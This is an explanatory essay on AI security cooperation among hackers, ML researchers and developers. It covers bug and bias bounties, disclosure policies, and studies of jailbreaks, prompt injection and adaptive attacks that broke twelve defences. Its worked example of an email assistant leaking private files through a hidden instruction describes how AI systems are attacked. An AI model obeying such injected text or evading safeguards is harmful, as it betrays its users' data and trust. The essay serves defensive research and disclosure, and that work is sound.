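# How ethical hackers, machine learning researchers and AI developers work together to secure AI systems

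## Who are the three groups, and what are they trying to secure?

AI security is the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in systems that use machine learning before somebody exploits them to do harm. These systems include chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that decide which part of a photograph to show. Three groups do most of this work. Ethical hackers look for security weaknesses with the owner's permission, or at least in good faith, and report what they find. Machine learning researchers study how models fail. AI developers are the companies and institutes that build models or products on top of them, and they are responsible for repairs because they can change the system. The three groups' cooperation is modeled on an older practice in software security, in which companies pay outsiders to break into their products. Whether that practice suits AI depends largely on the nature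 of machine learning systems.

### What each group does, and for what reward

Some ethical hackers draw a salary or work on contract, while others live on bounties. Companies pay a bounty for each valid report, usually only to the first person who reports a given weakness, so a week's work can earn nothing. Hackers mention money most often as their motive, but reputation, enjoyment of the puzzle and the prospect of a job also matter. Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hunters for *Bounty Everything* and found that they do insecure gig work, which large companies partly rely on to keep their systems secure.

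Machine learning researchers build their reputations mostly by publishing. They value general results, such as an attack that works on many models, a measurement that others can repeat, or a defence supported by a good experiment. A researcher who needs a paper has no use for a flaw in one company's login page, even though it may earn a hacker thousands of dollars.

AI developers want products that customers trust, and a weakness does them less harm if an outsider reports it privately than if a criminal finds it. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could let others check their claims, notes that developers also benefit by default from publicising good outcomes and keeping quiet about incidents.

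One person can belong to several of these groups, and developers have hackers and researchers on staff. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021) describes AI Village, which runs events at the hacker conference DEF CON, as a community of hackers and data scientists. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won a 2024 US Department of Defense contest to find social bias in a language model.

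### The layers of a machine learning system

A machine learning system consists of a trained model and its data, safeguards, tools and surrounding software, each of which can fail in its own way.

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Twitter once cropped the pictures in users' feeds with a model trained on public recordings of where people's eyes rest in an image. Outsiders later showed that the crops favoured some kinds of people over others, and Twitter concluded in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that the model had often learned such biases from its training data. Other companies that used the same recordings may have the same problem.

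The model itself is the mathematical function that training produces. A trivial change in its input can cause a disproportionately large change in its output. For example, one outsider showed that putting a plain border around a picture was enough to defeat Twitter's image-cropping model.

Developers then add safeguards. They train the model further to refuse certain requests, and they install filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The typical weakness at this layer is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to make a poison, then explain it to a user who finds the right wording.

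Many systems also connect the model to tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a program that runs code. This exposes the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a stranger could send a user an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private files. If an assistant follows that instruction while summarising the user's email, the files are leaked even though the user did nothing wrong. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker.

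AI systems also include ordinary software, such as login pages, databases and servers. A chatbot's website may not check who is asking for a stored conversation, which lets one customer open another's. This flaw doesn't involve machine learning, so a hacker who has never trained a model can find it.

The layers often belong to different companies, which complicates the repair. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on how people report problems in AI systems. Developers told them that a model's name alone doesn't give them enough information. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, come in several versions and modes, and people reach them through a website, a programming interface, or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a problem, the developer needs to know which version produced it and how the user reached that version.

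### The vocabulary of weaknesses and reports

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a security property, such as the secrecy of another user's data. "Flaw" is a broader term for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a system's safety, security or use policy. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been hurt. The missing access check on the chatbot's website is a vulnerability and therefore also a flaw, while image cropping that favours light skin is only a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers commonly say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

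Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. The developer's own staff or outsiders it invites may do it.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of specified weaknesses. The programme's scope is the list of products and kinds of problem it covers, and triage is the first sorting of reports by validity, severity and responsible team. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules for reporting weaknesses, with or without payment. Under either scheme, both sides commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the weakness and publishes after an agreed time. The delay gives the company a chance to fix the weakness before criminals learn of it, while the planned publication encourages it to act quickly.

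### Why a model is not ordinary code

Apart from jailbreak and prompt injection, these terms come from conventional software, in which programmers write the rules. If a website shows one customer another's records, an engineer can usually find the missing check, add it, and test that the fix works. A model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. Twitter's model had no written rule to prefer young faces to old ones that a programmer could delete. A developer with this kind of problem can gather other data and train again, train the existing model further, put a filter in front of it, or withdraw the feature. None of these is a patch in the usual sense. Further training may disturb behaviour that was fine before, and a filter blocks only what it detects. Twitter moved towards dropping the automatic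 crop.

Language models add a further difficulty because they are probabilistic. A model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random from the likelier candidates. The model may therefore refuse a request nine times and answer it in full the tenth. Testers account for this by reporting an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under stated conditions. Fixing a weakness of this sort often only lowers the rate, and even a low rate can leave a system vulnerable to repeated attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

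*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged in 2020 that the analogy between software bugs and the limitations of AI systems is imperfect. It concluded that a developer might sensibly pay for a report of a problem it cannot yet fix, because an accurate account of what a system gets wrong is useful to the people who rely on it. This differs from the arrangement that software companies had taken decades to reach.

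### From restraining orders to rewards

In 1995 the browser company Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security bugs in a test version of Navigator 2.0. Few firms followed. According to Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, the idea took off only nine years later, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical bugs.

Elsewhere, an outsider who found a flaw could still face legal threats. In 2005 the researcher Michael Lynn planned to speak at the Black Hat security conference about serious flaws in the software of Cisco's routers, and he and the organisers received a restraining order, according to the press history *Bug bounties*. Some companies saw no reason to pay for reports. Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bounties in 2013, writes on the site of her consultancy, Luta Security, that about three years earlier the company's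 executives had vowed never to pay for bugs; researchers were already sending Microsoft several hundred thousand reports a year for free. Google had by then started offering $1,337 per bug, and Facebook followed in 2011. A bounty gave the finder a legal alternative to publishing the bug at once or selling it to another willing buyer, such as a broker or a government.

The best-documented milestone is Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bug bounty. From 18 April to 12 May 2016, the Department of Defense allowed hackers to attack five of its public websites. It hired HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for others, to recruit participants and sort their reports. According to the department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people took part, the first report arrived after 13 minutes, and 138 of the 1,189 reports described valid vulnerabilities that nobody else had reported.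 Fewer than one report in eight was worth acting on, which explains why sorting reports takes up so much of the work in any bounty.

The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the department's earlier penetration tests (simulated break-ins) had missed all 138 vulnerabilities, and that a team on standby fixed every one. It also cites the department's estimate that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. That estimate is weaker evidence of the pilot's value than the 138 repairs, because nobody ran the audit and the figure comes from the programme's sponsor. The targets, however, were public websites, which are among the most familiar kinds of ordinary software.

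The department then drafted a vulnerability disclosure policy so that anyone could report a weakness in its systems without fear of prosecution. Hackers cared about permission as well as money, and people who test AI systems still face considerable legal risks.

### Bounties for algorithms

Two proposals in 2018 applied the idea to algorithms. In *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, the legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On argued that American anti-hacking law exposed outside auditors of algorithms to the same threats that security researchers had faced, and that the security field had worked around this through contracts, without a change in the law. She proposed an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" that would reward users and experts for reporting bias and deception. The obstacle, she wrote, was that it would take years before a "bias bug" cost a company as much as a data breach.

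In *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, Rubinovitz (2018) expected false reports and a reluctance to hire people to sort them, and assumed that each company would decide for itself what counts as bias. That assumption is a weak point, because a company accused of bias would be judged by its own definition.

Twitter tried the idea first. Users complained in October 2020 that its cropping model treated people unequally, and the company's own study confirmed it. Rumman Chowdhury, who had thought of a bias contest at DEF CON three years earlier, got approval for one in the summer of 2021. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave participants the model, its code and a week (30 July to 6 August) to demonstrate harms that the company had missed. Judges awarded points for the type of harm and adjusted them for factors such as its severity and the number of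 people affected. The prizes came to $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner.

The winning entry showed that the model was biased towards slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants reported similar harms, so the results are less likely to be flukes.

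Critics, whose objections Kucenko and colleagues collect, doubted that the experiment proved much about bounties. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, pointed out that Twitter had risked little because it had already published the model's faults and partly withdrawn it. The group also complained that a score which rises with the number of people affected steers participants away from harms to small groups, such as trans people. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, AlgorithmWatch praised the exercise's openness but judged that it fell far short of dealing with algorithmic harm. It noted that the algorithms behind the timeline and ad targeting stayed closed. It also noted that companies pay well for security bugs because regulators and customers punish breaches, while there is little such pressure over bias. Elazari Bar On describes the same obstacle,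 and later events support the point.

The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five programmes, all American, with prize pools of at most $24,000. They searched only in English, so they may have missed some. Twitter was still the only company to have held a bias bounty on one of its own AI tools. One of the five programmes was the Pentagon's 2024 contest, whose winner, Hoodlet, showed that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men.

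Twitter kept its contest separate from its security bounty, and said it would close any bias report sent to the bounty as "Not Applicable". The distinction between security and other kinds of harm persisted after the contest. Longpre and colleagues found, for instance, that Google's bounty for AI vulnerabilities sends reports about the content of a model's answers to a separate channel.

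## What does each group know that the others lack?

Ethical hackers and machine learning researchers test systems differently because they learned to attack them in separate fields. Hackers look for any way into a whole system and rely mainly on their own ingenuity. Machine learning researchers have mostly studied models in isolation, and they write programs that search for inputs on which a model fails. Developers have access to the system's internals, which outsiders rarely get.

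### Two traditions of attack

In computer security, a defence counts as strong if the best human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these attackers use software, but that a person nearly always comes up with the idea for a new attack. The exceptions are simple searches, such as guessing passwords or feeding a program random input until it crashes.

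About a decade ago, researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, found that short programs that needed little compute could fool image classifiers far more reliably than any person could. Most of these programs use gradients.

Suppose a classifier calculates a "cat" score from the colour values of an image. The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each colour value, and each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that value rises slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a model's weights, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient to adjust the image. If s(x) is the score for image x, a small change δ alters the score by about ∇s(x)·δ, which is each slope multiplied by the change in its colour value, all added together. If no value may change by more than ε, the most damaging change lowers the score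 by about ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes. A small photograph has about 150,000 colour values, so changes too slight to see can add up to a wrong answer. The approximation holds only close to the starting image, so the attacker's program takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

This success shaped what researchers meant by security. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), most researchers called a model robust if it still classified a certain percentage of altered test images correctly, but it was unclear how that standard applied to models in real use.

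Gradients work less well on language than on images. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can only replace a word with another word, and a small change of wording may shift a model's behaviour a lot or not at all. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce about a line of text. Human experts routinely do better by trial and error.

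The two traditions have had little contact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 69 papers on conventional security red teams with 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning the system for weak points or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, however, and at least one large company's team does both kinds of work.

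### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In July 2022, researchers and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss the security of machine learning. The opening talk presented a survey in which practitioners, when asked about securing their models, had replied "Why do so?" Several attendees from industry said that real attackers simply guess.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is by a group that included academics and staff of Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from a gradient-based attack. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify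 some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The group looked closely at 100 of the others and found simple visual tricks, such as distorted logos, that fraudsters had used for decades.

Facebook's spam detector shows why a gradient might be of little use to a spammer. It has four layers, and the first ones block bulk attacks, partly without machine learning. Few messages reach the large neural networks at the bottom. The verdict combines results from several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer may never find out how the model scored a message.

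Apruzzese and colleagues also complain that researchers measure the effort behind an attack badly, usually by counting queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 as adversarial machine learning, and none of these counted the attackers' working time.

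This evidence doesn't prove that attackers never compute gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they might. The phishing data would also miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because they include only cases the detector was unsure about. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats the claim that attackers don't compute gradients, applying it to software that detects intruders in computer networks, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues as support and so adds no independent evidence.

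*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which grew out of the company's conventional security testing. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based techniques take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. In one operation, testers combined several handwritten prompt injections to run code that extracted users' private data.

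In another operation, the flaw was outside the model, so a researcher who tested only the model would have missed it. A product that processed videos contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could have used a malicious file to reach the company's internal resources. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the internal network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues base their comparison of simple and gradient-based attacks on the judgement of experienced testers, and give no success rates to check it against. They also explain that attackers keep to simple methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. If developers block the easy attacks, attackers will have more reason to use harder ones, so the slogan about gradients is a poor guide to future attacks.

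### People and programs against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues studied what a determined attacker could do to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their creators' own tests, which typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

In the new tests, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to choose its next attempt. In one version, a language model wrote the attempts and the team trained it further on the scores. Another version kept the most successful attempts and produced variations of them, and a third used gradients. For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences. It rose from 2% to 96% against a model that its developers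 had trained to resist prompt injection. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. On a subset of the scenarios, the team's automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, compared with 100% for the participants. Hundreds of people achieved that 100% between them, so it is good evidence for inviting many hackers but only weak evidence that any one of them is better than the program. The comparison dates from October 2025, and attack programs that use language models are likely to improve as the models do.

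Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power, to test whether each defence could fail at all. They didn't measure how much effort each successful attack took, a factor that Apruzzese and colleagues consider decisive. A defence that failed in these tests may therefore still deter a fraudster with little time or money, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results do show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks doesn't prove a system is secure.

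The study was the kind of collaboration this subject calls for. Its contributors included staff of three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as academics from Northeastern University and ETH Zürich and members of HackAPrompt, which organises hacking contests. The defences they broke included a Google product. An OpenAI researcher ran the attacks that relied on further training, one from Anthropic ran the gradient attacks, and one from Google DeepMind ran the search. HackAPrompt's members organised the human contest.

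### What hackers can't find

Hackers don't always have the advantage. Simple programs easily beat people at breaking defences for image classifiers, because nobody can work out by eye how 150,000 colour values affect the classifier's score.

Gradients can help a defender even when attackers never compute them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied a gradient-based search to a malware detector already in commercial use. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes instead, and assumes the attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy. In its tests, the gradient identified the important parts of a file so well that trying many more candidates soon brought little benefit. A developer with access to the gradients could therefore quickly find a weakness that an outsider might find only through long trial and error.

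Programs are also better at measuring how often something goes wrong. A hacker can stop after one success, but some flaws appear only across many outputs. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because they could not have judged bias from a single picture of a male boss. The company's PyRIT software automates much of this kind of work by producing variations of a request and scoring the answers.

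A person must still decide what to look for. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that automated tools can't make that choice and are best suited to tests with clear limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they needed experts. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because a model that grades answers can also be fooled.

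Inside knowledge also makes attacks stronger. A developer's own testers start with that knowledge, while a hacker has to guess. One of the 12 defences relied partly on a hidden check, and the automated search beat that defence 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the full design, the success rate rose to 95%.

Outsiders have even less access to the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their models and data. Each of the six attacks that researchers study most was possible in some real systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than these companies allowed. Outsiders generally could query a model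 and see its answers, or had no access to it at all. These limits make some academic attacks less urgent. They also make a bounty unlikely to uncover a weakness to tampered training data, because honest outsiders can't try the attack. The developer has to run that test itself or give somebody special access.

### Few people have all the skills

Survey evidence suggests that few people know both machine learning and security well. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning. Of these, 82% said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on models. Only 17.3% claimed knowledge of all three. Respondents rated themselves, so these figures may be too high.

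For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. For example, a participant might start a sentence about fooling a classifier and end it talking about cryptographic keys. But they tended to describe whole workflows, with data sources and several connected components, while most academic work examined a single model. The practitioners therefore had a better sense of what an attacker would face.

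More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. The professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with such worries. Twelve people are too few to draw firm conclusions from this difference, and some of the results were close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. One p-value for security was 0.035 and one for machine learning was 0.056. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so part of the sample probably leaned towards security.

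The students' answers suggest one reason for the gap. Most had played capture-the-flag games, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacking websites this way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning.

People who already red-team language models also tend to come from the machine learning side. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 of them. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and seven focused on safety or security. Only three worked in industry and 15 were doctoral students, so the figures mainly describe universities. Companies may draw on a wider range of people. The 17 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study in China, included product managers, contractors and a specialist in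 crisis management.

Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of red team to merge. Attackers take the easiest route through a system, whether it runs through a model or a database, so a team that tests only one of these isn't imitating an attacker. A system can also be vulnerable because of how its parts interact, even if each part is secure on its own. Those who disagree think AI is fundamentally different from other software. They favour separate bounties and separate centres for handling reports, and fear that established security procedures would hold back a young field.

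The two positions partly overlap. Sinha and colleagues accept that many weaknesses in AI have no known fix, and that security teams would have to change how they report these weaknesses. A joint team could test the whole system but use different rules for handling a model's failures than for handling a broken login page.

### One email assistant, three testers

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their email and send messages for them. In a similar example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a prompt injection makes the assistant show its user a malicious link. An assistant that can send email could also leak private files.

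A hacker would start with the fact that anyone can write to the mailbox. She would list what the assistant can open, such as attachments and the address book, and every way that information can leave. She would also check whether the assistant asks before it sends, and whether one employee's assistant can open another's mailbox, which depends on an ordinary access check. If she finds a complete route, she can set up a test mailbox, send it an email from outside and show that a private file comes back. This proves that the harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether a small variation would get past a fix.

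A machine learning researcher would want those numbers, so he would prepare hundreds of test emails, run each several times and count the successful attacks. Suppose the developer then adds a filter and 100 fresh attempts all fail. The filter might still let some attacks through. If the true success rate were 3% and the attempts were independent, 100 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The researcher would then adapt his attacks to the filter, as Nasr and colleagues did, and check how much legitimate email it blocks. But he would probably work with a simulated mailbox, where he wouldn't discover that the real mail server lets one employee's assistant read another's messages.

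The developer can see things that neither of them can. Its engineers can switch off the filter to see whether the model resists the attack by itself, and they can search their records for signs that someone has already tried it on a customer. They can also redesign the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. A better filter isn't enough under that assumption, but the developer could have the assistant ask for the employee's approval before it writes to a new address.

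Approval makes the product slower to use, and the developer can best judge how many customers would accept the delay. The developer also has a commercial incentive to conclude that they wouldn't. If it adds the approval step, the hacker can look for a way around it, and the researcher can measure how often busy employees click "approve" without reading the message.

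## What will AI companies pay hackers to find?

AI companies pay most readily for ordinary software security flaws, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's messages. Fewer companies pay for jailbreaks, and hardly any pay for false answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for certain jailbreaks, but only to people they have approved. Each company decides which problems its bounty covers, so a hacker can do skilled work and earn nothing for reporting a problem outside that scope.

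### From scope to publication

Suppose the hacker testing the email assistant gets it to leak a private file. Before she reports this, she has to check whether the company's bounty covers it. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's public security bounty covers weaknesses in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with the content of the model's answers, including jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), which go to a separate email address. It also excludes some ordinary attacks, such as overloading a server or tricking employees into revealing passwords.

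Next she writes the report. Anthropic asks for a working proof of concept, which shows that somebody can exploit the weakness, and for steps that let a stranger repeat the attack. She must open her accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach her username to her web requests, which helps the company confirm what she did. She may do only what is needed to prove the weakness exists, and she must leave other people's accounts alone. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI's newer safety bounty has a similar rule that any account used as the victim must be a test account belonging to the researcher.

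During triage, staff try to reproduce the attack and check whether someone else reported it first. Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities that share a cause. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is supposed to show a permission prompt before it runs a command. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass that prompt. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. A company has good reason to pay only once for each fix, but this can be hard on hackers, who can't see its internal list of known problems.

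Triage staff also have to deal with reports that nobody has checked properly. Anthropic reserves the right to reject false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or language models. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a growing number of unreliable reports, some written with AI.

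The company that pays for a valid report also rates its severity, which largely determines the payment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes two methods that companies use to rate AI weaknesses. Google assesses the impact of a weakness and how likely someone is to exploit it, while Microsoft publishes a table of severity levels for common weaknesses in machine learning systems. OpenAI has the final say over priority, but *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (HotHardware, 2025) reports that the company promises to explain any downgrade. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that hackers resent slow replies, limited feedback and arguments over severity.

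Companies promise less about fixing the weaknesses that hackers report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it sets no deadline for a fix and commits only to what is feasible. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it to change only its documentation.

Publication is the last step. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody until it has given written confirmation. When outsiders report technical vulnerabilities in its products, OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known security weaknesses, and adds records to the public CVE list. Its policy also promises to credit the researchers.

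### What 264 companies accept

Many AI companies offer no such process. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh selected 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report a weakness at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% offered a bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying, and the other 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. The team may have missed some reporting channels, but hackers would probably have trouble finding those too.

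Companies that provide models were much more likely than the rest to have a channel. Only 8% had none, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI weaknesses in their rules. The table shows how many times those rules accepted or refused some of the main kinds.

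| Kind of weakness | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its details) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are too small to support precise percentages. There were only 11 mentions of jailbreaks, so one company changing its rules would move the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. But no policy refused data access, while most refused jailbreaks, and that difference is too large to dismiss as chance. Companies also wanted to protect their own property. Google said it was interested in model extraction because a model's architecture and weights are often sensitive intellectual property.

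Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three groups: 46 "proactive", 115 "silent" and 103 "restrictive". The last label is misleading, because 96 of those 103 are the companies without any reporting channel. The other seven had a channel but explicitly refused reports about AI. One of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, said it was excluding products based on language models temporarily.

The silent companies accept reports but don't mention AI in their rules, so a hacker can't tell how they would respond to a report of a prompt injection. Some would take it seriously. Cursor, for example, had fixed a weakness that let a prompt injection run any code through its coding agent, even though its policy didn't mention AI. Another 49 silent companies used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose report forms include an AI category, but a hacker still can't be sure the company will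 accept a report in that category.

Of the 46 proactive companies, nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla, explain which AI reports they want and often give examples, such as Skyscanner's sample query for testing bias. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly list products or types of attack. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, directed AI problems to an email address or form without offering a reward. The boundaries between groups are approximate, because the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the team counted only 48 policies that mention AI.

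These policies are also recent. The earliest change the team found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI from its bounty. Seven companies updated their rules on AI in 2023, and at least 20 did so in 2024. The team stopped collecting data in August 2025, and some of its findings are already out of date, including its description of OpenAI.

The team also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap doesn't prove that companies have chosen the wrong priorities, because the database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed.

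### Do AI weaknesses need rules of their own?

Companies differ so much partly because they disagree about what makes something a vulnerability. On one view, only the result matters. If an outsider can read a customer's private data, the company should pay for the report, whether the attack used a malformed database query or an instruction hidden in an email. A company that takes this view doesn't need a separate AI policy. It can add its chatbot to the list of products in scope and apply its existing rules.

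The counts fit this view fairly well. When a policy described an AI weakness by the security property it violates, such as the secrecy of data, it accepted the weakness in 29 of 32 cases. Policies were much less consistent when they named a technique, such as a jailbreak, or a harm outside conventional security, such as a hallucination. Although 82% of companies have no rules specific to AI, this is poor evidence that they think their existing rules are enough, because the figure includes companies with no rules at all.

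Supporters of this view could say that only the public's expectations have changed. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, arguing that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a chatbot can write the whole letter rather than just correct one that somebody else wrote.

The opposing view is that AI weaknesses need their own rules, and perhaps their own staff, because nobody can patch a model like ordinary code. For this reason, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bug bounty in 2023. TechTarget reported the company's argument that such issues fit badly into a bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs". In a 2024 copy of the programme's rules, OpenAI directed these reports to a web form and said it would not pay for them, though it said it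 might in rare cases reward academic research on model safety.

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for refusing reports about AI. The most common, which eight companies gave, was that the finder could show no real impact. This is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to swear. It's less convincing when a company counts only security impact, because a model can discriminate, as the one in the Pentagon's bias contest did, without exposing any data.

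Seven companies refused weaknesses that result from a model's expected behaviour. Skyscanner, for example, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". But a failure that a developer expects can still harm the person it affects. Piao and colleagues also point out that such statements imply companies are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. Four companies gave the same reason more frankly, saying that they accepted a low risk. GitHub described this as a trade-off between security and usability.

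Five companies objected that they couldn't reliably reproduce the problem. This is a real difficulty for triage staff, who may try an attack three times and see nothing. A company can address it by stating how often an attack must work to qualify, as OpenAI has since done.

Two companies, one of them OpenAI, said that they couldn't patch the problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already argued in 2020 that an accurate report is worth paying for even if no repair exists yet. A developer that can't correct its model can still improve a filter placed around it, since the filter is a separate component that outsiders can test and engineers can update. Anthropic's safeguard bounty takes this approach.

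Piao and colleagues are wary of this solution because it resembles the history of ordinary software. The security engineer Ross Anderson summed up the usual strategy there as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They expect customers to buy filters for products that were insecure from the start, while researchers take turns inventing defences and breaking them.

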